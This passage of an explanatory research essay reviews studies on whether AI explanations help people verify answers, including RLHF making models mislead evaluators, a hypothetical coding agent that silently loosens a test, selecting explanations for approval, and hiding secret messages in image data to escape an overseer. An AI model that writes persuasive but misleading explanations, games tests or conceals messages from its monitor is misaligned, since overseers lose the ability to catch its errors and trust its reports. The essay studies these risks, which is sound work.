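Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate, and like the certificates for problems in NP, it can only prove that a solution exists. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a solution.

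A reader who can verify an AI's answers can benefit from it even when most of them are wrong. In another of their examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether its answer is right. Both people accept its right answers and classify the remaining images themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

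A small change to the task can remove the benefit of an explanation. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't help much, because the reader also needs the shortest paths to the other two. Highlighting text also works for some questions and not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

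On this view, faithfulness matters little for checking a single decision. If an agent finds the right fix by trial and error and then writes a sound argument for it, the programmer can use the argument to check the code, even though the agent didn't use that reasoning to find the fix.

Fok and Weld compared their claim with 29 results from earlier experiments. They asked whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

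| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Results | Person and AI together beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after seeing the experiments' results. Knowing that an explanation failed to help may make someone quicker to classify it as uncheckable.

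### When people and the AI are equally good

Two of the three exceptions come from an experiment that Fok and Weld helped to run. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in earlier experiments where explanations were reported to improve people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who would have done better still by copying its answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants classified beer reviews and book reviews as positive or negative, where the AI was right 84% of the time, and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, where it was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each version of each task.

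On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, they were right 88% of the time. On the other two tasks, explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence either. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so people's accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

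Explanations by human experts didn't significantly improve accuracy, but on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Readers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, readers who saw the explanation for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of its mistakes on this task, and that they trusted it less after seeing a few.

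The disappointing results extend beyond explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reported in a press release that combinations were most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and that they often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work.

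Approving a code change is a decision, and agents are getting better at code, so both findings are discouraging for the programmer. However, an operator may not care most about average accuracy. A programmer who adds nothing on a hundred ordinary changes may still be worth having if she stops a disastrous one. The experiments are also fairly old. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes a search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, before models that write long reasoning traces were in common use.

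### A score for error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposed error verifiability, a measure of how well a model's explanations help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An accuracy figure for people and AI together doesn't show this for a particular model.

A rater, who can be a person or a language model, judges whether an answer is right under one of two conditions. In the answer-only condition, the rater sees the question and the answer. In the answer-plus-justification condition, the rater also sees the explanation that the model wrote for its user. The answer-only judgement gives an idea of how hard the answer is to check without the explanation. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer was right and whether the answer-only judgement was correct:

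| | The answer is wrong | The answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judgement was mistaken | False positive (FP): the rater accepted a wrong answer | False negative (FN): the rater rejected a right answer |
| Answer-only judgement was correct | True negative (TN): the rater rejected a wrong answer | True positive (TP): the rater accepted a right answer |

They then measure how often a rater who sees the justification judges the answers in each cell correctly. Let G be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let c₀ be 1 if the answer-only judgement is correct, and cⱼ be 1 if the judgement with the justification is correct. The score for the false-positive cell, v_FP, is the average of cⱼ over all answers with G = 0 and c₀ = 0. The other three scores work in the same way, and the overall score is their mean:

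v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a rater who sees its justifications accepts every answer. Her raw accuracy is 90%. But her accuracy is 0 in the two cells of wrong answers and 1 in the two cells of right answers, so v_bal is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same score that tossing a coin would give on average. The example assumes a less trusting rater in the answer-only condition, because two of the cells would be empty if that rater also accepted every answer.

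The equal weights keep a model's many right answers from hiding its few errors. A bank that loses far more from a bad payment than from a needless delay might still give the cells of wrong answers more weight.

#### Nineteen students and three language models

Zhu and colleagues tested the two conditions on 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test in mathematics and English. The students judged answers to 40 competition problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers with a justification and eight without, and had at most four minutes for each. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

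Each condition had only about 145 judgements, so the difference amounts to about four judgements and could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that justifications weren't much help to these students, who had time to work on the problems themselves, but it doesn't show that justifications hurt.

Three small commercial language models judged the same 40 answers. When they had to reply at once, they were correct 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% of the time with the justification. Without the justification, they did just as well (85.0%) when they could first write up to 256 tokens of their own reasoning. If the programmer has only ten minutes to check 400 lines, she may likewise depend on the agent's paragraph far more than a colleague who has spent the morning on the fault.

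The rest of the study relies almost entirely on the three language models as raters. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but many errors could still fool a small language model and not a student, or the reverse.

### Better models and harder errors

The more accurate models in the study often had lower scores for error verifiability. This was especially clear on grade-school word problems:

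| Model | Right answers | v_bal | v_FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.223 |

The last column covers the wrong answers that raters had accepted in the answer-only condition. Raters caught about 60% of these errors when given a justification from the small Llama model, but about 7% when given one from DeepSeek-V3. Llama 4 Maverick was one exception to the pattern. On the competition problems, it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.833.

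Part of the pattern may have a harmless cause. A model that gets 97% of the problems right probably fails on the hardest or most ambiguous ones, where anyone would have trouble spotting an error. The four cells adjust for difficulty only crudely, by dividing problems into those that raters judged correctly from the answer alone and those they didn't. The scores for wrong answers also depend on very few problems, because Zhu and colleagues drew 200 questions from each set and a model that gets 97% of them right gets only about six wrong.

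They also followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, it learns to favour the preferred answer in each pair it sees. Preference training raised Tulu's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 65.9% to 82.2%, but v_FP fell from 0.717 to 0.602, which means the share of these errors that raters missed rose from about 28% to about 40%.

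Tulu's overall v_bal on these problems also fell, from 0.854 to 0.823. On the other three sets of questions, v_bal rose after preference training for both Tulu and OLMo. But the average hides a difference between wrong and right answers. Across both models and all four sets, raters did worse after preference training in 14 of the 16 cells of wrong answers and better in 14 of the 16 cells of right answers.

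We would expect this result if preference training made every explanation more convincing, whether or not the answer was right. The errors that remain after training may also be harder ones. Raters' higher scores on right answers fit either hypothesis, since a better model may give better reasons as well as more persuasive ones.

### Rewriting the justification

Rewording an explanation might expose errors that the original wording hides. Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite justifications from three small models without changing the answers. It put the reasoning into numbered steps, made it more formal, or removed repetition and filler. On the grade-school problems, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models. Removing repetition and filler lowered it most, by 0.058 to 0.080, even though it left less to read. Results on the other question sets were mixed.

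They also tried adding expressions of doubt to each model's least confident answers. This typically raised v_bal by less than 0.02, and adding doubt to every answer often worked at least as well. The models' confidence often didn't reflect whether an answer was wrong, so it was a poor guide to which answers needed a warning.

Two other methods did better because they gave the reader new information. The one for mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase, has two steps:

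1. A language model compares the justification with several alternative answers to the same question and notes where they disagree.
2. It rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps, keeping the original answer.

For the billing fault, this would be like having the agent diagnose the problem five times from scratch and marking every point where the diagnoses differ. The method raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two sets of mathematics problems, mainly by helping raters catch wrong answers. It had no consistent effect on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that calculations can be checked against each other for inconsistencies, whereas a factual claim needs evidence from outside the text.

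Their method for factual questions, oracle-rephrase, provides that evidence. A model lists the claims in the justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Notes then appear in the text beside the doubtful claims. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086. But anyone with access to the stronger model could ask it the original question instead, which makes the gain less impressive. The reader also has to trust the stronger model's labels, which may be no easier for her to check than the original claims.

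### Which step led to which?

People who read a reasoning trace also try to work out how one step led to another, and an operator needs to get this right to find where an agent went wrong. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can identify these connections, using traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school mathematics problems.

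The researchers first had to find out which sentences depended on which. To test whether sentence 7 depended on sentence 4, for example, they deleted sentence 4, kept the rest of the first six, and had the model write sentence 7 again. They turned off the randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model compared the old and new versions, and the researchers counted a dependence only if the two clearly differed in meaning. They checked 200 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with all of them.

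Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a trace up to a marked sentence and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences the marked sentence depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the marked sentence would have started without that earlier sentence.

Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best reader scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and people with a background in science or engineering did no better than others. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers agreed on an answer, but the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time. Readers scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on those from Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

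In one question, James runs several 60-metre sprints a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option of the four is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead began writing about what it should work out first. One of the wrong options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious choice.

The example also points to the same weakness in the test as the deleted step about the square root of 144. The 60 metres were in the original problem too, so the model could still find the number after the researchers deleted the restatement. Some of the answers that Levy and colleagues marked wrong may therefore have named sentences the model did use, in which case people read traces somewhat better than 29% suggests.

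Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that the reasoning she takes from a trace is the reasoning the model followed. The test is weaker evidence about whether she can find a mistake in the trace, because she can see that 3 × 60 is not 150 without knowing which earlier sentence the model relied on.

### Changing the layout

Some designers have tried to make readers more careful through cognitive forcing, such as requiring people to think about a problem before they see the AI's advice. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies found that such measures reduce overreliance but don't make people better at knowing when to rely on the AI. Another approach is to keep the AI's reasoning the same but present it in a form that makes mistakes easier to see.

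*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four layouts for solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The first was plain text. The second let readers move through the text one step at a time, with colours to help them follow each number. The third showed the solution as simplified program code next to a list of the variables. The fourth was a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities. The three interactive layouts also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in view.

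The researchers assigned 125 undergraduates to one layout each and had them check ten solutions without a time limit. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to identify the faulty step.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
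| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with any of the interactive layouts did significantly better than those with plain text at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step. They were also slightly faster, but no difference in time between any two layouts was statistically significant.

Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained an error, so a student who marked them all as wrong would have judged 90% correctly, which is better than any of the four groups did. We therefore can't tell from the share of correct judgements whether students read carefully or were just suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire the students. How often students identified the faulty step is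 better evidence, because a student who is merely suspicious still has to work out which step is wrong.

The trial also provides very little evidence about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution. If nine of the agent's ten changes were good, a layout that made the programmer more suspicious could make her spend hours looking for faults that weren't there.

Each planted error was in a solution of four to seven steps that an undergraduate could easily recalculate. An agent's account of a 400-line change can't be complete in the same way. A diagram of the paragraph might help the programmer see that the lock doesn't follow from the diagnosis, but it couldn't show her the loosened test, because the paragraph doesn't mention it. To show her the test, the interface would also have to use the version history.

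## Explaining versus persuading

The agent might write either of two paragraphs above the billing change, and the short, smooth one would probably win approval faster. If the agent's training rewards approval, it will tend to write paragraphs like that one, whether or not they help the programmer find the loosened test. Arbital's list of unsolved problems includes explaining things to programmers without putting them "inside an argmax for how well you are 'explaining' things". The argmax of a function is the input that gives its highest value.

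In *User maximization*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the general principle that telling an AI to maximize a quantity that depends on how its user responds means telling it to optimize the user. In his example, an AI that maximizes the probability that it carries out its user's instructions has a reason to get the user to give easier ones. Likewise, an agent that maximizes the chance that the programmer says she understands has a reason to get her to say so, and helping her understand is only one way to do that.

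### Two ways to choose an explanation

Let E be the set of explanations an agent could give for a change. For each explanation e, let A(e) be the probability that the programmer reports understanding the change after reading e. Let J(e) be the share of later questions about the change that she would then answer correctly. An agent could choose either

e_A = argmax A(e) or e_J = argmax J(e), with e ranging over E.

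Suppose the agent has three drafts. Half of the later questions are about the payment code, such as what happens if two requests arrive together. The other half are about the tests, such as whether they would still catch a double charge.

| Draft | Reports understanding, A(e) | Right on payment code | Right on tests | Right overall, J(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 40% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
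| Full, with the loosened test | 80% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Smooth, without it | 95% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The smooth draft ranks first by how well she says she understands, but the full draft ranks first by how accurate she is later. After reading the smooth draft, she does worse than guessing about the tests because she believes they are intact. Her reported understanding still correctly ranks the full draft above the muddled one. Its only error is ranking the smooth draft first, but an agent that maximizes reported understanding will choose that draft.

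### Why selecting for approval goes wrong

The argument behind the example has three premises:

1. Approval is an imperfect sign of understanding.
2. Selecting explanations for approval favours whatever earns it, including features that don't improve understanding.
3. The stronger the selection, the wider the gap between approval and understanding.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Readers in the beer review experiment liked expert explanations that didn't make them more accurate. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports the reverse. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a prediction, helped people do the task but scored lower on satisfaction and simplicity.

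The second premise can hold even if no one intends to deceive. If a developer rewards approved explanations, training makes the features those explanations share more common, and the developer may not know what those features are.

For the third, suppose one draft in 100 contains something that wins almost anyone's approval without helping her understand, such as an invented statistic. An agent that writes one draft has a 1% chance of including it. If the agent writes ten and keeps the one most likely to win approval, the chance is about 10%, and with 500 drafts it is over 99%. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares generating many responses and picking the most persuasive to having a team of speechwriters.

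However, a wider gap doesn't always leave the reader worse off. Suppose approval is the sum of two independent scores, one for how much a draft teaches and one for its polish, and both follow the same bell curve. On average, the most approved of ten drafts scores about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean for teaching, and the most approved of 1,000 scores about 2.3. Polish rises by the same amount, so approval overstates teaching by more, but the reader still learns more from the draft chosen from 1,000. Selection does harm only if polish can raise approval further than teaching can. That is plausible for difficult material, since an honest explanation may leave a reader with doubts.

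In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to plans. He expected an AI that seeks approval to find a plan that would kill its operators but that they would mistakenly approve. The AI wouldn't have to make any prediction error, because it would correctly predict their approval.

### Teachers select explanations too

Optimizing an explanation for its effect on the listener isn't always wrong, since good teachers do it too. They drop the example that confused last year's class and keep the one that made pupils nod.

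The objection is right that selecting for an effect on the listener isn't a problem in itself, since it depends on which effect and how hard the teacher searches for it. Her pupils also do homework and sit examinations, which can show her that their nodding was misleading. And she tries only a few versions of a lesson each year, whereas training can compare many thousands of explanations. A teacher paid only for the number of pupils who said they understood, and never shown an examination result, would be in much the same position as the agent. The objection therefore narrows the argument to cases where approval is the main thing selected for and nobody checks it against anything else.

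### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Some training selects for approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether this training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch.

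The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

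For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that the students mostly wrote simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

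| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

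After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and no longer argued for one answer before concluding in favour of the other. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer small, named parts. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model got better at the task and misled people far less often. That fits the first premise, because only the reward had changed.

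#### The failed replication

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on part of this result. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories in the reading task to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could tell which answer was right, so the latter could learn little except how to make its answers sound right.

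Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave both models the full stories and had the first model reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the missing text problem but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though they no longer saw its reward rise while its accuracy fell. They fixed only this set-up and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

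They were less critical of the programming result. The training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

That version includes a reply from the original authors. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long source either. The second argument is a fair defence, since the reward model was in much the same position as a programmer with ten minutes to check 400 lines. The cut-off texts are still a problem, because her agent has normally read the code it is explaining.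 The reading results are therefore weak evidence about well-run training. The programming result is less affected by these problems and closer to her case.

The critics accept the general argument that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. As the previous section described, raters became worse at catching wrong answers after models went through preference training, which also supports the argument.

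### Longer explanations and more confident readers

If approval is an imperfect sign of understanding, some features of an answer should raise approval without helping readers judge the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that length is one such feature. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. UC Irvine (2025) describes the main result as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know.

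The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often people were more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words. The briefest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, with no explanation. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses. Most participants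 couldn't have answered the questions themselves, so they had to rely mostly on the text, whereas a programmer who can run the code depends less on the explanation.

People's judgements were better on both measures when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found this by recalculating from existing responses, not by running a new trial. When the model's confidence was low, they counted only responses to explanations that began with words such as "I am not sure", and when it was high, only responses to explanations that began "I am sure". The result suggests that a few words can help a reader more than an extra paragraph, provided they carry true information about the answer's reliability.

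### AI against expert persuaders

A system that learned to win approval instead of explaining would be well able to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI or a human tried by text to change someone's view on a British policy question. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions and had done about eight hours of paid research. Coaching them with a tool that let them practise against the AI narrowed the AI's lead but did not close it.

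The AI normally wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. These are correlations between group averages, so they can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people.

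Persuasion studies measure something close to A(e), as defined above, rather than J(e). The researchers told the AI to persuade people of an assigned position, whereas an operator tells her AI to explain. Policy opinions have no answer key, so a ten-point shift could mean that people were misled or that they learned something. The participants were also talking to an unfamiliar AI in a paid survey, with no code to test and no customers to protect. The study therefore doesn't show whether or how often AI explanations mislead operators.

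Its findings about false claims are more relevant. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. An operator who says she understands is reporting something very close to that feeling.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting beliefs, but a programmer approves a change within minutes, before the effect would have faded.

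Limiting how much an agent can write, which both studies might seem to support, would reduce claims that impress a reader without informing her. But it could also lead the agent to omit the sentence about the loosened test.

### Taking the listener out of the argmax

Two proposed remedies avoid optimizing the listener's response at all. Like the operator-looping principle, they come from a list of safety principles in a work of fiction that Yudkowsky co-wrote. A reader reposted the list on the Alignment Forum. Nobody has tested the list as a whole, and its value lies in its reasoning.

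Conceptual legibility means that an AI thinks, as far as possible, in concepts its operators could describe briefly. They can then inspect the thinking directly, and less of it needs explaining. The alternative in the list is an AI that has a plan its operators can't understand and sends them words chosen to put their brains into a state it has defined as "understanding". To fix the billing fault, a legible agent would prefer one ordinary lock to an intricate scheme of its own, even if the scheme ran slightly faster.

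This works only where familiar concepts are good enough for the task. It is also hard to do with language models, since even Anthropic's J-lens could put only a small part of a model's activations into words. Training a model to have more readable activations might only teach it to make them look readable, which would bring back the original problem.

The other principle is to have a separate component check for safety, without the planner using its answers to improve the plan. If the planner looks for a way to finish a task within a day, the component might check whether the result will have effects over the next year. It gives a yes-or-no answer, which can trigger a simple warning. The two must judge safety by different methods, or they could make the same mistakes. In the billing case, a separate program could compare the old and new tests, ignoring the agent's paragraph, and stop the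 change if any test had become more lenient.

Christiano relied on a similar condition. He thought a classifier could learn to recognise most instructions to which a person had even a 1% chance of objecting vigorously. But he added that something might go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to get past the classifier, which he thought should never happen. This condition is easy to break by accident. If the agent sees each warning and revises its plan until the warnings stop, it is searching for a plan that the questioner accepts. A developer who tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest warnings is doing the same search by hand.

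#### Rewarding what the listener gets right

A third remedy keeps the selection but changes its target from A(e) to J(e). After reading an explanation, the listener answers questions about the work, and the agent's reward depends on how many she gets right. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano proposed an experiment on people using the same measure. Experts such as physicists, acting without regard for the truth, would try to convince a layperson with little time. The organisers would control only what the experts were rewarded for, and would compare the layperson's answers with those the experts would have given. In one version, a second expert argues against the first, an idea that later became AI debate. Christiano warned that human experts may be too polite or too bad at deception for success with them to carry over to AI.

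Some researchers already score explanations this way. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) had people read explanations of a game-playing agent's decisions and pick the goal it was pursuing, such as eating dots or surviving. With one explanation method, users consistently picked the wrong goal, which a satisfaction survey could easily have missed.

Training can also delay the rating until the listener has learned more. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method that collects feedback after simulating the consequences of the model's advice. In its human study, shoppers learned how a purchase had turned out and then decided whether to keep or return it, which let the researchers measure regret. In tests outside the training domain, models trained this way did better on every measure than models trained on immediate feedback. The method depends on the simulation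 revealing the fault, and a loosened test may have no visible consequence until someone next breaks the payment code.

Rewarding the listener's later accuracy still trains the agent to choose explanations by their effect on the listener, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. In the example with three drafts, if nobody asks about the tests, the smooth draft scores 90% and the full one 85%, and training would again favour the smooth one. An agent that could predict the questions might also teach only the answers to those. The examiners would have to draw questions from everything that could matter, keep them secret until the explanation was finished, and know the right answers without relying on the agent.

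## Explanations that no operator can fully check

An examiner can mark the programmer's answers about the billing change because someone could, with enough effort, work out what those 400 lines do. For some of the work people hope to get from AI, there may be no such examiner. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people can't consider all its possible strategies and so can't predict precisely what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is watching and on what the agent can affect. A novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but he knows it won't knock over the board. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't surprise people, because they can play perfectly too.

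An AI system is usually unpredictable because it is more skilled than the people trying to predict it. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But a less capable system can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that people handle badly. A coding agent might make a test pass in a way no programmer would have considered, even if it is no better at programming than they are.

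People can often check a plan that they couldn't have foreseen. Someone who would never have found the factors of 8051 can still multiply 83 by 97. Yudkowsky describes a stronger case, in which the agent uses facts that people lack, and they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it in advance. In his example, people in the 11th century want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over parts of it, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone explained it or switched one on.

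Arbital gives effable optimization, the search for plans that people could follow in words, as the opposite of uncontainability. Christiano described a drawback of restricting an agent to such plans in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Its operators can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large share of what the AI could do for them. The billing company would lose very little by refusing, since plenty of ordinary locks would stop the double charges, but operators would lose a lot if every design that works is inscrutable.

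### Too long, too advanced or too strange

More time makes it possible to check some inscrutable explanations but not others. Length is the easiest problem to solve this way. At ten seconds a line, one person would take about 24 working years to read the 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis, and a hundred people would take about three months. If a hundred people split the work, none of them would have read the whole argument, but each could have checked that their part followed from the parts before it.

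A short explanation can also need knowledge that the reader lacks. The sketch of the air conditioner is one example. Another is a one-line remark that two servers don't share a lock, which means nothing to a programmer who has never worked with more than one server. More time helps her only if she can spend it learning and has something to learn from. A week might be enough to understand the lock, and a physics degree might be enough to understand the accelerator, but she can't do either in the ten minutes before a meeting. For online checking, the company would do better to find someone who already has the knowledge.

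The hardest explanations to check use concepts that no person has. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions about society from principles that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. Rereading such an explanation wouldn't help, and there would be no expert to consult. People might eventually work out how the AI's concepts correspond to their own. The researchers suggest that this could take a few years of studying the model directly, but they couldn't say how people would recognise the right correspondence.

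They consider this kind of gap plausible because training a model to predict something differs from how people come to understand it. A model that predicts how proteins fold might cost far less to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to build the model that only predicts.

### The plagiarised novel

Operators can struggle to check an AI's work long before the AI has alien concepts, because it may know an ordinary fact about the work that they don't. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Taylor (2016) illustrates it with a system that developers have trained to write original novels. The system may be much less intelligent than the person who judges its work, but it can copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The judge would see the copying at once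 if she compared the two books, but she doesn't know which book was copied.

An overseer needs to know what the agent knows about an action. Being cleverer than the agent is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) formalizes this. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). The action's true value to the overseer is U(y). Maximizing the reward amounts to maximizing the true value if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, meaning A can't predict in which direction the overseer will be wrong.

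The novel-writing system can predict the judge's mistake. Suppose the judge would give its best original work 6 out of 10 and a disguised copy of a classic 9, but would give the copy 0 if she knew what it was. The system knows which one it is submitting, so it expects 9 for copying and 6 for original work. In the billing case, the agent knows that it loosened a test, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will overvalue the change as the judge overvalues the copy.

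Both sources also describe a case in which no amount of intelligence would help the overseer. A system produces pictures of cats, and the overseer wants to be sure that they contain no secret messages. The system can encrypt a message and store it in the least significant digits of the image data, which would look random anyway. Without the key, the overseer can't distinguish these pictures from ones with no hidden message, so she has to give both the same score.

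#### Asking for a report, or raising the penalty

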